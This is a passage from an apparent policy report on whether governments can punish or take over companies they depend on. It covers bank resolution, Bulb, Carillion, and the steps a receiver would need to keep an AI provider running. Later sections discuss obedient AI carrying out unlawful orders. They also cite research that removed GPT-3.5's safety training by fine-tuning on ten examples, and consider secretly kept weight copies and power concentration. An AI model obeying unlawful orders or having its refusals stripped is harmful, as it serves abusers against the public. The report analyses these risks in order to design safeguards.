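The gaps are large and fit the view that Ireland is gentle with companies it needs, but there are other possible reasons for them. In the last case, the Irish regulator already planned to order Facebook to stop the transfers and thought adding a fine would be disproportionate. (Facebook never had to stop, because a new agreement between the EU and the United States made the transfers lawful before the deadline.) Capture may also play a part. In 2025 the government appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of the regulator's commissioners, although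 this came after all three cases.

The regulator has since imposed heavy fines without the other countries having to overrule it. In 2024 it fined LinkedIn €310 million, even though LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, is one of Ireland's largest taxpayers. In 2025 it fined the Chinese-owned TikTok €530 million. By then, its fines since 2018 exceeded €4 billion. Companies have appealed against most of them, and by the end of 2024 the regulator had collected only about €20 million.

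Ireland's dependence has therefore not stopped large fines, though it may have delayed or reduced some. Researchers could test for reductions by checking whether the regulator proposed lower fines for similar offences when the company paid more Irish tax. They would also need to compare its drafts with those of other countries' regulators, because a board that often raises fines might do so regardless of which regulator proposed them.

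### Delaware's change of company law

Most large American companies are legally registered in Delaware, a small state. Fees and taxes on registered companies bring in roughly a quarter to a third of its general revenue, depending on what one counts. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla after a shareholder sued. Musk moved Tesla's registration to Texas and urged other companies to leave Delaware, and in early 2025 the press reported that Meta was considering leaving.

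On 25 March 2025 Delaware's governor signed a law that limited shareholders' access to company records and made it harder for them to challenge deals between a company and the people who control it. Emails obtained by CNBC showed that the governor had met Meta's representatives within days of the report that Meta might leave Delaware.

Delaware did not depend on Meta itself, but it feared that one company's departure would start a general exodus, so dependence is still a convincing explanation here. The state limits the yearly tax on even the largest companies to $250,000, so losing a hundred of them would have cost it at most $25 million a year. In Ireland, by contrast, the loss of a single company would matter.

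Some legislators may also have thought the courts had become too hostile to controlling shareholders, and lawyers who had represented Musk's companies helped write the bill. Private revenue forecasts from the weeks before the vote would help show how much the fear of an exodus mattered. So would the legislature's response if a court again angered company founders while registrations were growing strongly. A legislature that acted mainly from fear of losing revenue should then leave the ruling alone.

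Delaware changed the law instead of declining to enforce it, so a count of dropped cases would miss this kind of leniency. The change also affects OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both Delaware companies. Their shareholders now have less power to sue if the people in control abuse their position.

### OpenAI's restructuring in California

OpenAI began as a charity and later set up a business under the charity's control. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would end that control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to object, because charitable assets must serve their original purpose. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with both.

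In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring. The company denied planning to leave. In October the attorneys general allowed a revised version. Under it, the charity holds about 26% of the business, appoints its board and keeps a committee that can halt the release of unsafe models. Sam Altman wrote that he had told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

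Critics thought the charity had given up too much. Bonta, however, listed a promise to stay in California among the concessions he had won. If the state had to offer something in return for that promise, it had less to bargain with when it asked for safeguards. OpenAI was also under pressure, since investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on the restructuring.

Delaware earned very little from OpenAI, yet its attorney general accepted much the same terms as California's. This suggests that California's financial interest did not decide the outcome, though the two offices worked together and may have influenced each other. Early drafts from each office would show whether California asked for less. Both states may also have settled because a lawsuit would have taken years and they could have lost.

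### The pardon of Samsung's leader

Lee Jae-yong, who leads the South Korean electronics company Samsung, went to prison for bribing a friend of the country's president. He was released on parole in August 2021. A year later a new president, Yoon Suk-yeol, pardoned him. The government said the country needed business leaders to help it through an economic crisis. Lee's sentence had already ended, so the pardon mainly lifted a ban that kept him from holding a position at Samsung.

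Officials openly gave dependence as their reason, though they meant Samsung's exports and investment more than its taxes. They may have exaggerated how much the company needed Lee. Samsung earned a record profit in 2017, when he spent most of the year in jail. Much of that profit came from a boom in computer chips, and large investments may have waited for his return, but the factories clearly kept running without him.

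About three-quarters of South Koreans supported the pardon in one poll, so Yoon had a reason to grant it even if Samsung could have managed without Lee. Yoon pardoned the head of the much smaller Lotte group on the same day. Researchers could compare executives convicted of similar crimes to see whether the chance of a pardon rose with the size of the company or varied with the state of the economy.

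The courts punished Lee before a president pardoned him, so the prosecution was real. But executives can anticipate a pardon, and Lee's father, who led Samsung before him, had received two. If an AI executive expected the same treatment, the threat of prison would deter them less than the length of the sentence suggested.

### Revenue that a firm cannot take with it

Governments could make it harder for companies to use the taxes they pay as leverage. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies usually charge. At a rate of 10%, the government would collect 10 cents on each $1 of use. The money would go to the country where people use the AI, wherever the firm is based. A firm that moved its profits abroad after a fine would still owe the tax on its sales, and could avoid it only by giving up that country's customers to its rivals. Irwin and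 colleagues acknowledge that the countries where the leading AI firms are based might block such a tax.

Governments could also save the money. Ireland plans to save about 13% of its corporation tax between 2026 and 2030, and Cronin argues for saving more. If Ireland saved its whole windfall, losing one of its largest taxpayers would mostly reduce its savings, so ministers would have less reason to worry about paying for hospitals and schools when a regulator proposed a fine.

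## How failing banks, utilities and contractors are taken over

Governments can sometimes remove a company's owners and managers without stopping its service. A state agency may take charge of a bank on Friday and reopen it on Monday with the same branches, staff and cash machines. In the model of enforcement, such a takeover would hurt the owners much more than the public, which would make it an unusually credible penalty. But legislators wrote most of these powers for companies that have run out of money, so they may not apply to a profitable company that breaks the law.

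### The steps of a bank takeover

Ordinary bankruptcy suits banks badly because it freezes payments while a court decides who gets what, and depositors can't wait that long for their money. Many countries have therefore adopted resolution regimes, which are legal powers and plans for taking control of a failing firm while its vital services continue. Their common standard, the Key Attributes, comes from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. According to the Board's *Summary of document history* (2024), the standard's twelve parts apply to any financial institution whose failure could endanger the wider system.

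Planning for a bank's failure starts while the bank is healthy. The bank usually writes at least some of the plans, which are often called living wills. The Expert Group on Banking Stability's *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023) explains that a large Swiss bank writes one plan for saving itself and another for keeping its essential Swiss services running if the first plan fails. The regulator, FINMA, writes the plan for taking the bank over.

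When a bank is no longer viable and has no reasonable prospect of recovering, the authority takes control and usually replaces the senior managers. It can temporarily stop the bank's trading partners from cancelling their contracts because of the takeover. It does not need the consent of shareholders or creditors. In Switzerland, they can later sue for compensation, but a court cannot undo the takeover.

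Next, the authority can transfer the business to a buyer or to a temporary "bridge bank" that it runs, or make investors cover the losses through a bail-in. It then restructures what is worth keeping and sells or winds down the rest.

### How a bail-in works

Suppose a bank has assets of 100. It owes 70 to depositors and 20 to investors who hold bail-in debt, which the authority may cancel or turn into shares. The remaining 10 is shareholders' equity. The bank then loses 18 on bad loans.

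| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 82 | 82 |
| Deposits | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Bail-in debt | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Equity | 10 | −8 | 12 |

The loss wipes out the equity and 8 of the debt. The authority converts the remaining 12 of debt into new shares, so the former lenders now own the bank. Depositors lose nothing, because they would lose money only if the loss exceeded 30.

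The authority could instead convert only 4 of the debt and leave the other 8 in place. The bank would be solvent again, but a further loss of 5 would make it insolvent. A full conversion is safer when nobody knows how bad the loans are.

A bail-in restores a bank's capital but brings in no cash. If depositors wanted 30 back the next morning and most of the 82 was in mortgages, the bank would have to borrow, probably from the central bank. A takeover plan therefore needs a lender as well as investors who can absorb losses.

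### Why Switzerland set aside its plan for Credit Suisse

The crisis at Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks, tested these arrangements in March 2023. Clients and investors had lost confidence in the bank because of repeated scandals and management errors, according to FINMA (2023). The bank still had plenty of capital, but in early October 2022 clients withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. A second run began in March, after several American banks failed and a large shareholder ruled out investing more.

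According to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the Swiss regulator had worked for months with American and British authorities on a plan to take over Credit Suisse, and the plan was ready. It would have wiped out the shareholders, cancelled about 16 billion francs of the riskiest bonds and converted another 57 billion into shares. The bank would have reopened on Monday 20 March under new managers and with far more capital.

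On the Sunday, the government arranged a sale to Credit Suisse's rival UBS instead. Shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs. Holders of the riskiest bonds lost everything, although shareholders normally lose their money first. (In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that cancelling those bonds was unlawful, and the regulator appealed.) The central bank offered the two banks up to 250 billion francs in loans, and the government promised to cover up to 9 billion of losses. UBS later gave up that guarantee without using it, and the state earned about 200 million francs in fees.

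Swiss officials said that selling the bank would restore confidence faster. Thomas Jordan, then head of the central bank, thought a bail-in during such a nervous week could have set off a global financial crisis. Investors might have dumped similar bonds issued by other banks. A bail-in was also legally difficult because Americans held many of the bonds, and exchanging them for shares counted as a securities sale under American law. Registering that sale would have taken far longer than a weekend, and American regulators do not confirm in advance that a deal is exempt.

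The official reviews disagree about how much these dangers mattered. The Financial Stability Board concluded that the plan could have worked, though it was judging its own standard. The Expert Group on Banking Stability, set up by the Swiss finance ministry, did not settle whether officials had rejected a workable plan or one they considered unrealistic. Most of the people it interviewed thought the risks were manageable. It also noted that the central bank can in practice veto a takeover, because a takeover needs central bank loans and the bank does not have to explain a refusal. The central bank did not threaten to withhold loans in this case.

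Credit Suisse had earned full marks for its resolution planning months earlier, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). This preparation enabled officials to take over the bank, but they preferred a less drastic option. The plan may still have helped, because without it the government would have had a worse alternative to a sale and might have had to accept almost any terms UBS asked for. If UBS itself fails, there will be no other large Swiss bank to buy it.

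### How the United States took over Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, lost more than $40 billion of deposits on 9 March 2023 and expected to lose another $100 billion the next morning. Officials closed the bank on 10 March and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the FDIC at first promised immediate access only to insured deposits, up to $250,000 per customer. Two days later, the government feared runs on similar banks and used an exception for threats to the whole financial system. This let it protect every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The FDIC moved both businesses into bridge banks, replaced their boards and sold most of their operations within about two weeks.

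Protecting the uninsured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank cost an estimated $14.2 billion, which the FDIC planned to recover by charging other banks. The cost was high partly because the bank had no bail-in debt. If the bank in the example had raised 90 from depositors and nothing from bail-in debt, a loss of 18 would have left assets of 82 to repay the 90, and depositors or their insurer would have lost 8.

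Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management* reports that Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, called the performance of the American and Swiss regimes "mixed" because they preserved stability but needed public support. The American result is more encouraging for enforcement than the Swiss one because shareholders lost their investment, most senior executives lost their jobs, and customers could access their money on Monday. But the American banks were regional, and the government protected their customers partly by making a promise that was not in its plans.

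### Special administration and Bulb

Utilities also have to keep operating while creditors argue. Britain therefore has special administration, a form of court-supervised control of an insolvent company that puts keeping the public service running ahead of paying creditors.

When a small energy supplier fails in Britain, the regulator Ofgem normally moves its customers to a competitor. Energy prices had soared when Bulb failed in November 2021, and 29 suppliers failed within a year. Bulb had 1.5 million customers, and officials considered it too large for the usual process, so Ofgem, with a minister's consent, asked the High Court to put it into special administration. The court appointed three administrators from Teneo, an advisory company, and the government agreed to provide up to £1.7 billion.

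Bulb's customers noticed little, and the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023) found that the company kept operating normally. But the administrators could not run it quite as a private owner would. Energy suppliers usually fix the price of some of the energy they buy in advance, but the government told the administrators to buy most of it only a day ahead. Ofgem advised against leaving Bulb so exposed to price changes. Prices then fell, and the government's decision saved an estimated £240.7 million.

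Finding a new owner for Bulb was harder than taking control of it. The sellers approached 77 companies and investors, but only Octopus Energy made a final bid. In December 2022 Octopus paid £113 million for Bulb's customers, and the government kept paying for their energy until the end of March 2023. A special legal scheme moved Bulb's licence and contracts to a new company without the usual permissions.

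An early official forecast put the cost to the public at £6.5 billion. By January 2023 the estimate had fallen to £3.02 billion, most of which Octopus Energy was due to repay. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, said the government "took a risk" on energy prices. Octopus says it made its last payment in September 2024 and the deal earned the government a profit of £1.5 billion. That figure seems to leave out much of what the government spent on running Bulb before the sale. The Courier reports a gain of nearly £1.3 billion, which covered all but about £6 million of the cost. An official letter quoted by Utility Week also put the shortfall at around £6.1 million, although the final figure was still uncertain.

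Bulb's takeover cost the public almost nothing, but ministers could not have known that in 2021. If they had been deciding whether to punish a healthy supplier, they would have had to allow for a bill of several billion pounds.

### Step-in rights, Birmingham prison and Carillion

A government that buys a service can write step-in rights into the contract, which give it the power to take over the service. Lenders sometimes have these rights too.

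Britain's Ministry of Justice took over Birmingham prison in August 2018 after inspectors found violence, widespread drug use and staff who had lost control. The security company G4S had run the prison since 2011. The ministry sent in a new governor and 30 extra officers, and cut the number of prisoners by about 300. In 2019 it made the takeover permanent, and G4S paid £9.9 million towards the cost. The takeover was for poor performance, as G4S was solvent throughout. The ministry could manage it because it already ran most of the country's prisons.

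Carillion was much harder to replace. The company cleaned hospitals, cooked school meals, maintained prisons and built roads under about 420 public contracts. It collapsed in January 2018 with only £29 million in cash, too little even for an ordinary administration, so it went straight into liquidation. The government paid the liquidator to keep services going, and auditors later estimated the cost at £148 million. Most services continued, and about three-quarters of Carillion's British staff moved to new employers. But work on two large hospitals stopped, and they opened years late.

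Officials had begun contingency planning after the company's first profit warning in July 2017, yet public bodies kept giving it contracts. Officials also had no living will for the company as a whole. Each customer could plan to take back its own cleaning or catering, but hundreds of separate plans would not keep a shared payroll or head office running. The government later began asking important contractors to prepare living wills.

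### What kept services running

Takeovers are easier when the authority can separate the service from the rest of the company. Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary had its own licence and deposits but depended on its American parent for technology. When the Bank of England sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1, it had to coordinate with the FDIC to keep that technology available. The Financial Stability Board's *Guidance on Arrangements to Support Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2024) warns that disruption to shared services could stop a bank's critical work, and a recent addition to the guidance covers digital services.

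The staff also have to stay, because new directors can take over in a weekend but cannot learn every system in that time. Octopus offered every Bulb employee a job and 94% accepted, according to the company's account in National Sustainability News' *Octopus Energy pays £3bn for Bulb bailout*. The Financial Stability Board found that plans for keeping key staff were critical in the American bank failures, and that a lack of well-developed plans could delay a bank's takeover.

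Money has to be available on the first day of a takeover. The Swiss government had to create its public guarantee for central bank loans by emergency decree, although officials had already drafted the rules. When the contractor Carillion failed, the British government had to decide how to pay for the liquidation while hospitals still needed the company's cleaners.

Rehearsal helped the FDIC, whose staff had practised setting up bridge banks. Silicon Valley Bank did not test in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve, and it struggled to do so during the run. It had filed its first living will only three months before it failed. In Britain, a parliamentary committee found that preparations for a failure like Bulb's had not covered everything needed to oversee the special administration. The government's reply, in UK Parliament's *Bulb Energy*, lists a joint handbook, a "break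 glass pack" for the first 96 hours, two reserve administrators and regular wargames.

Such preparations need constant checking. In *Recovery and resolution*, the Swiss regulator FINMA again judged that the emergency plan of PostFinance, a large domestic bank, was not ready. FINMA also wants banks to prepare more than one option for handling a failure. Planning for Credit Suisse was weak in this respect, because officials had a detailed plan for a bail-in but none for selling the whole bank after a takeover.

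### Takeovers triggered by misconduct

A power to take over only insolvent companies is of little use for enforcement. Their owners have almost nothing left to lose, and the power does not apply to profitable companies that break the law, whose owners have a lot to lose.

Removing the owners of a healthy company also raises the question of compensation. Under Swiss rules, creditors and shareholders should not normally lose more in a resolution than they would have lost in an ordinary insolvency. In the example, the shareholders would have received nothing after the loss of 18, so the state would owe them nothing. If the state had taken the bank before the loss, they could have claimed up to 10. A takeover on those terms would transfer control without costing the owners much, so the state would have to punish them with a fine. But the transfer of control may matter more than the financial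 penalty if the aim is to stop an executive from giving unlawful orders.

Under some laws, even a solvent firm can be taken over for misconduct. American regulators can put a bank into receivership for hiding its records from examiners, wilfully violating a final order to stop a harmful practice, or being convicted of certain money-laundering crimes. In England and Wales, a court can put a water company into special administration if it has broken its main duties so seriously that it should not keep its licence.

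Authorities seem reluctant to use such powers on large companies. TD Bank kept its owners and its charter after its guilty plea in 2024. In May 2025 the English water regulator fined Thames Water £122.7 million, mostly for failures in its sewage operations, but did not seek special administration. Thames Water serves about 16 million people, and the government would have had to fund it after a takeover. Ministers also hoped private investors would rescue the company, so misconduct was only one of their considerations.

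Southeastern, a British train company, failed to declare more than £25 million it owed to taxpayers. In October 2021 the government refused to renew its contract and put a state-owned operator in charge. It later fined the company £23.5 million. The trains kept running because the old owners controlled very little that was essential to the service. The staff transferred to the new operator, leasing companies owned most of the trains, and the tracks were already publicly owned.

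## What taking over an AI provider would require

Southeastern's owners were easy to replace because they controlled very little of what was needed to run the trains, whereas the owners of an AI developer control much more. A government that removed them would have to keep the model running on machines that often belong to another company, with the help of engineers who might resign. No government is known to have tried this.

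In the earlier example of a benefits office, suspending the supplier would cost the public just over $6 billion, twice what the punishment was worth to the government. Suppose instead that a receiver (the person or agency that a court puts in charge of a firm) kept the service running well enough to cut the harm from $20 million a day to $2 million during the 300 days needed for a replacement. Including $50 million for switching, the public cost would fall to 50 + 2 × 300 = $650 million, plus the receiver's expenses. The threat to remove the owners would then be credible. But if the service failed after ten days, the cost would climb back to almost $5.9 billion.

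### What has to keep working

| Part of the service | Who usually holds it | Can an order transfer it? | What happens if the holder refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, often with copies on cloud companies' servers | Yes, as a file | Someone may withhold the keys that decrypt the file, or delete it |
| Computing capacity | Often a cloud company | The rental contract, usually | The service stops until the receiver finds other machines |
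| Serving software | The developer | Yes, as code | Newcomers may need months to understand it |
| Engineers | Nobody | No | The service runs for a while, then faults pile up |
| Security | The developer's and cloud company's staff | Passwords and keys, but not know-how | Former staff may keep access, and thieves may find it easier to get in |
| Safety monitoring | The developer | The software, but not the people who review its alerts | The model keeps answering while misuse goes unnoticed |
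| Customer contracts | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Usually, with a court's approval | Customers leave, or the reseller cuts them off |

The weights are the easiest part to move, but copying them does not take them away from their previous owner. An executive who kept a copy could go on giving the model orders, using far fewer machines than it takes to serve millions of customers. To stop unlawful orders, the receiver has to find every copy and cancel every password.

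Computing capacity is harder to secure. A cloud company could lawfully cut off a receiver who didn't pay. It might also have its own interests in the dispute, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in developers whose models they host. Developers also tune their serving software to particular chips, so moving to another cloud could mean rewriting part of it.

No order can make an AI provider's engineers stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A court-appointed receiver would have more authority than that board, but employees could still leave. Many engineers also own shares in their company, so a takeover that made those shares worthless would cost the people the receiver most needed a lot of money. The receiver would probably have to offer them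 large bonuses.

### The first day, week and three months

A hospital group might use one provider's model to answer patients' messages, summarise records and check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. A court might then remove the provider's owners on a Friday evening.

On the first day, the receiver takes over the administrator accounts, cancels the old managers' passwords, forbids anyone to delete anything and promises the cloud company that it will be paid. The model should stay as it was, because any change might break something. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a guide to withdrawing faulty models, recommends offering customers a substitute such as an earlier model, especially where safety is at stake. An earlier model would help the hospitals only if it ran on machines that the dispute could not affect.

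Meanwhile the hospitals have to decide which uses they can risk. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) sorts AI systems by whether a customer could switch to another model, fall back on a simpler method, or do neither. Another model could summarise records, and receptionists could answer messages. The prescription checks could return to older rule-based software if someone had maintained it. Shelby warns that a fallback does not exist if the staff who once did the work have left or forgotten how.

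During the first week, the model may keep replying on time while its answers get worse, which Shelby calls silent degradation. The hospitals could watch for this by running 200 old cases with known answers through the model every day. If it normally gets 2% wrong, they should see about 4 errors a day, and 14 would be an obvious warning. A rise to 3% would produce only about 6, which could easily be chance. After a week they would have about 42 errors instead of the usual 28, enough to suspect a real change. The hospitals might therefore use a degraded prescription checker for a week before noticing, which is a good reason to move that task first.

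After three months, a frozen model would lack information about new drugs and medical guidance, and its software would need security updates. Customers would be leaving, reducing the receiver's income. By then the receiver should have sold the business, found new managers for it or helped customers switch. Selling to a rival would be quickest but would leave the hospitals with fewer suppliers to choose from next time.

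### What governments can order now

European and British law lets officials supervise some technology suppliers to banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that regulators have designated 19 suppliers as critical under it, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 signalled that DORA could eventually reach specialist AI companies. Marc Andries, who helps to direct the oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, though there is no timetable. The companies may hope that official supervision will reassure potential customers among banks.

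Under DORA, the lead overseer can inspect a designated supplier, demand information, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties. It cannot replace the managers or run the service. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the supplier, but this would cause the disruption that makes governments hesitate to act. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also reports doubts about how much control European regulators would have over American cloud providers.

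British regulators have a broader power. Under Part XVIII of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they may direct a "critical third party" to do, or refrain from doing, anything they specify, if this seems necessary or expedient for their objectives. Directions can take effect immediately. A regulator could perhaps order a designated AI company to keep a model available to banks for six months. But the owners would remain in charge, and if they disobeyed, this power alone would not give the regulator anyone to run the model.

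The British regime doesn't yet cover any dedicated AI developer. It had nine designated companies by 17 November 2026, including four cloud providers (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). A parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury to add major AI and cloud providers before the end of the year (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*). Designation takes about six months, which is too long to start in the middle of a crisis (Linklaters, *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*). The Act also requires a possible threat to the stability of the financial system, or to confidence in it, so a company would not qualify just because every hospital relied on it.

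The American Defense Production Act covers more of the economy. It lets the president make companies put orders necessary for national defence ahead of their other business, and allocate materials, services and facilities. The government used it in 2020 to obtain ventilators, so it might also cover hospital software. But the power to prioritise contracts expressly excludes employment contracts, so engineers could still resign.

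The Act does not clearly allow a takeover either. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. A year earlier, President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but he did not use that power. The companies' own managers ran the mills for the government until the Supreme Court ruled, eight weeks later, that Truman had no authority to take them.

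Ordinary bankruptcy can keep a company running, but it is for companies in financial trouble. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimated that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt most frontier AI start-ups. That estimate predates Anthropic's record share sale, so it probably no longer holds for the largest developers. In an American reorganisation under Chapter 11, existing managers normally stay, although a court can replace them with a trustee for fraud or gross mismanagement. Suppliers generally can't cancel a contract just because the company has filed for bankruptcy, but they can insist on payment for new services.

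New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* warns that bankruptcy would shut down an AI service and sell its weights and users' data to the highest bidder, perhaps a foreign one. This describes a Chapter 7 liquidation better than a reorganisation, which a developer with many paying customers would be more likely to choose. American officials can already review foreign purchases for threats to national security. The more serious problem with bankruptcy is that the court mainly protects creditors, who might be better off if the company dropped an unprofitable contract with a hospital.

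### Proposals for AI firms

New Consensus has published the most detailed proposal for taking over an AI firm. A new federal agency would act as receiver for failing "systemically important technology institutions". A council of officials would choose these firms by their size, their links to other industries and how hard they would be to replace. The agency could remove a firm's managers, run it as a bridge company and forbid anyone to delete its model weights. Firms would have to prepare technical documentation and continuity plans, and place copies of their code in escrow with an outside party, which would hold them until they were needed. Taxes on AI chips and large training runs would help fund the plan.

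The plan has two weaknesses as an enforcement tool. It applies only to firms that are failing or likely to fail, so a profitable lawbreaker would escape it. It also values a firm at its physical assets plus software and patents with proven revenue, minus its debts. A healthy firm with physical assets of 30, proven software worth 20 and debts of 25 would be valued at 25, even if investors thought it was worth 100. Taking a lawbreaker's company at that price would be a severe penalty, but the US Constitution requires just compensation for property the government takes, and courts usually start from market value.

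New Consensus would also limit a penalty that already exists. The Federal Trade Commission has forced companies to delete models they trained on unlawfully obtained data. Under the proposal, the government could instead clean up such a model and keep it. Customers would not lose the model, and the owners would still be punished if they lost their shares.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a similar label, "Systemically Important AI Institution", as part of a scheme that would begin as a voluntary pilot. Macro-prudential rules deal with dangers that build up across an industry, such as several developers sharing the same flaw. Mehta would estimate how much damage a misaligned model could do by multiplying three quantities:

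effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems. A model with 100 units of training compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 40. Models with higher scores would need more testing and tighter controls. The score measures danger rather than dependence, so a modest model that a ministry couldn't replace might score low. Mehta's separate label for whole firms accounts for how deeply others rely on them.

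Mehta adapts the bank's living will into a plan for safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. The hospitals need a plan to keep a safe model running when the danger comes from its owners. A government would want both plans, because it might not know at first whether the model or the owners were at fault.

Some campaigners want no special regime. PERI's *No More Bailouts* argues that Congress should require failing AI firms to go through bankruptcy without public money, and a draft House resolution introduced in October 2026 has much the same aim. A receiver would then have to pay the first week's computing bill from customers' fees or private loans. An industry levy like New Consensus's would avoid that difficulty without using general taxes.

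Businesses already use escrow for ordinary software, and governments could extend it to model weights. The developer would deposit an encrypted copy of each new version, with the software and instructions needed to run it, and the escrow agent would release them on a court's order. The agent would need to test each deposit, because one missing component could make the rest useless. The copy would also give thieves another target. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, cites research suggesting that even heavy spending on security might not stop the most capable states from stealing a model.

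### The receiver as a new principal

The receiver of a bank takes charge of its money, its records and its employees, who can refuse an unlawful order. Whoever holds the weights of an obedient AI controls a workforce that will carry out such orders. If a receiver replaces an executive who gave the AI unlawful orders, the receiver gains the same power the executive had.

That power could extend well beyond the company. The receiver could change the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, which would alter the advice given in every hospital and ministry that used it. The receiver might also read what their staff typed. Building models that refuse unlawful orders, as O'Keefe and co-authors recommend, would help less against someone who can retrain the model. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by retraining it on ten examples,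 for less than 20 cents.

A receiver's control might also outlast the appointment. A receiver who sells a bank gives up control of it, but the receiver of an AI firm could sell the business and secretly keep a copy of the model weights. No inspection could prove that every copy was gone.

A narrow mandate would reduce these dangers. The law could let the receiver serve existing customers with the existing model and repair security faults, but not train the model, give it new tasks or move the weights elsewhere. A judge would have to approve exceptions, such as an update for new medical guidance. The court could also appoint an independent engineer, since few judges could tell a security repair from a change that weakened the model's refusals. Outsiders should keep a log of every administrative command, so that the receiver cannot erase it. The log need not include patients' conversations.

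The court could also divide the key that decrypts the weights, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. If the key were the number 7, the court could draw the line y = 7 + 3x and give three people one point each, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them could draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person alone would learn nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around. They can also require three or more people by using curves with more bends instead of a line.

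If any three of five key holders could unlock the model's weights, and each had an independent 10% chance of joining in an abuse, at least three would join only about 0.9% of the time. But five officials who owed their jobs to the same president would not be independent, so a court, the company's staff and a customer such as a hospital group should each choose some of the holders. Dividing the keys protects only the stored file. Once the model is running, the receiver can give it orders without unlocking the file again, so retraining it or changing its standing instructions should also require several people's approval.

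The most serious objection is that a government might use the takeover power against a firm that had done nothing wrong. Mehta warns that even with much weaker powers over AI developers, officials could spy on the developers' capabilities, demand backdoors or retaliate against firms that had fallen out of favour. If a takeover law had existed during the Anthropic dispute, officials might have tried to remove the managers who had set limits on Claude's use.

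Mehta suggests judicial review, an oversight board, strict limits on how officials may use the data they collect, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. A court should rule before a takeover, because a later ruling could not recover weights that officials had already copied. A receiver under close court supervision may well be a safer principal than an executive who has already given unlawful orders. That would not hold if ministers controlled the receiver, since they also command the police and the army. New Consensus would add more possible principals by giving academic and non-profit researchers access to a failed firm's weights under safety rules.

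A government could often use a milder remedy than a takeover. A court could ban one executive from the company and appoint a monitor, leaving the engineers and the weights in place. Important customers could also hold their own installed copies of the model, as the Pentagon did with Claude, so that the service would survive a dispute over the company. These copies would reduce the need for a receiver, but each one would give another party control of the model.

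### How to find out whether it would work

A convincing rehearsal would give the files in escrow to a team that had never worked for the developer. The team would try to run the model on rented machines and pass the hospitals' tests, first with the developer's engineers on the phone and then without them. The time this took would be T in the formula for the public cost. If the team needed two days, and the hospitals could cope for a week without the model, a takeover would be feasible even if most of the developer's staff walked out. If the team needed three months, the takeover would depend on persuading the staff to stay.

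Other people should try to make the rehearsal fail. Some could play the dismissed managers and try to keep a copy of the weights or a working password. Mehta proposes similar exercises that would measure how long an insider trying to steal from a developer goes unnoticed. Someone should also play a corrupt receiver, to see whether the key holders and the log would stop an unauthorised order.

Real cases so far provide only limited evidence. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection AI, which had developed a chatbot called Pi. The chatbot stayed online under new managers, but the company stopped competing to build the most advanced models. However, the staff left on friendly terms, and no hospital depended on Pi. The bankruptcy of a developer with a large public contract would be more informative, particularly if its founders opposed the court and left with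 their engineers.

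## Whether more capable AI would make firms harder to replace

When the Pentagon dropped Claude, it could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok instead. It might have had no adequate substitute if one company's AI had been far better than the rest. An obedient AI that capable might also let a few executives do things that now take thousands of willing employees. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its December 2025 level. The worry is that today's evidence will be a poor guide once later systems arrive.

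### How a lead of a few months could grow

The leading developers have usually been within a few months of one another. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Could a company overpower nations?*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that a lead of a few months could matter much more once AI greatly speeds up AI research. Each model would help build the next, so the leader might make progress in weeks that used to take a year.

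One way to see the effect is to measure tasks by how long a skilled person would need for them. If the length of task that AI can manage doubles every D months, and a competitor is G months behind, the leader can manage tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(G/D)

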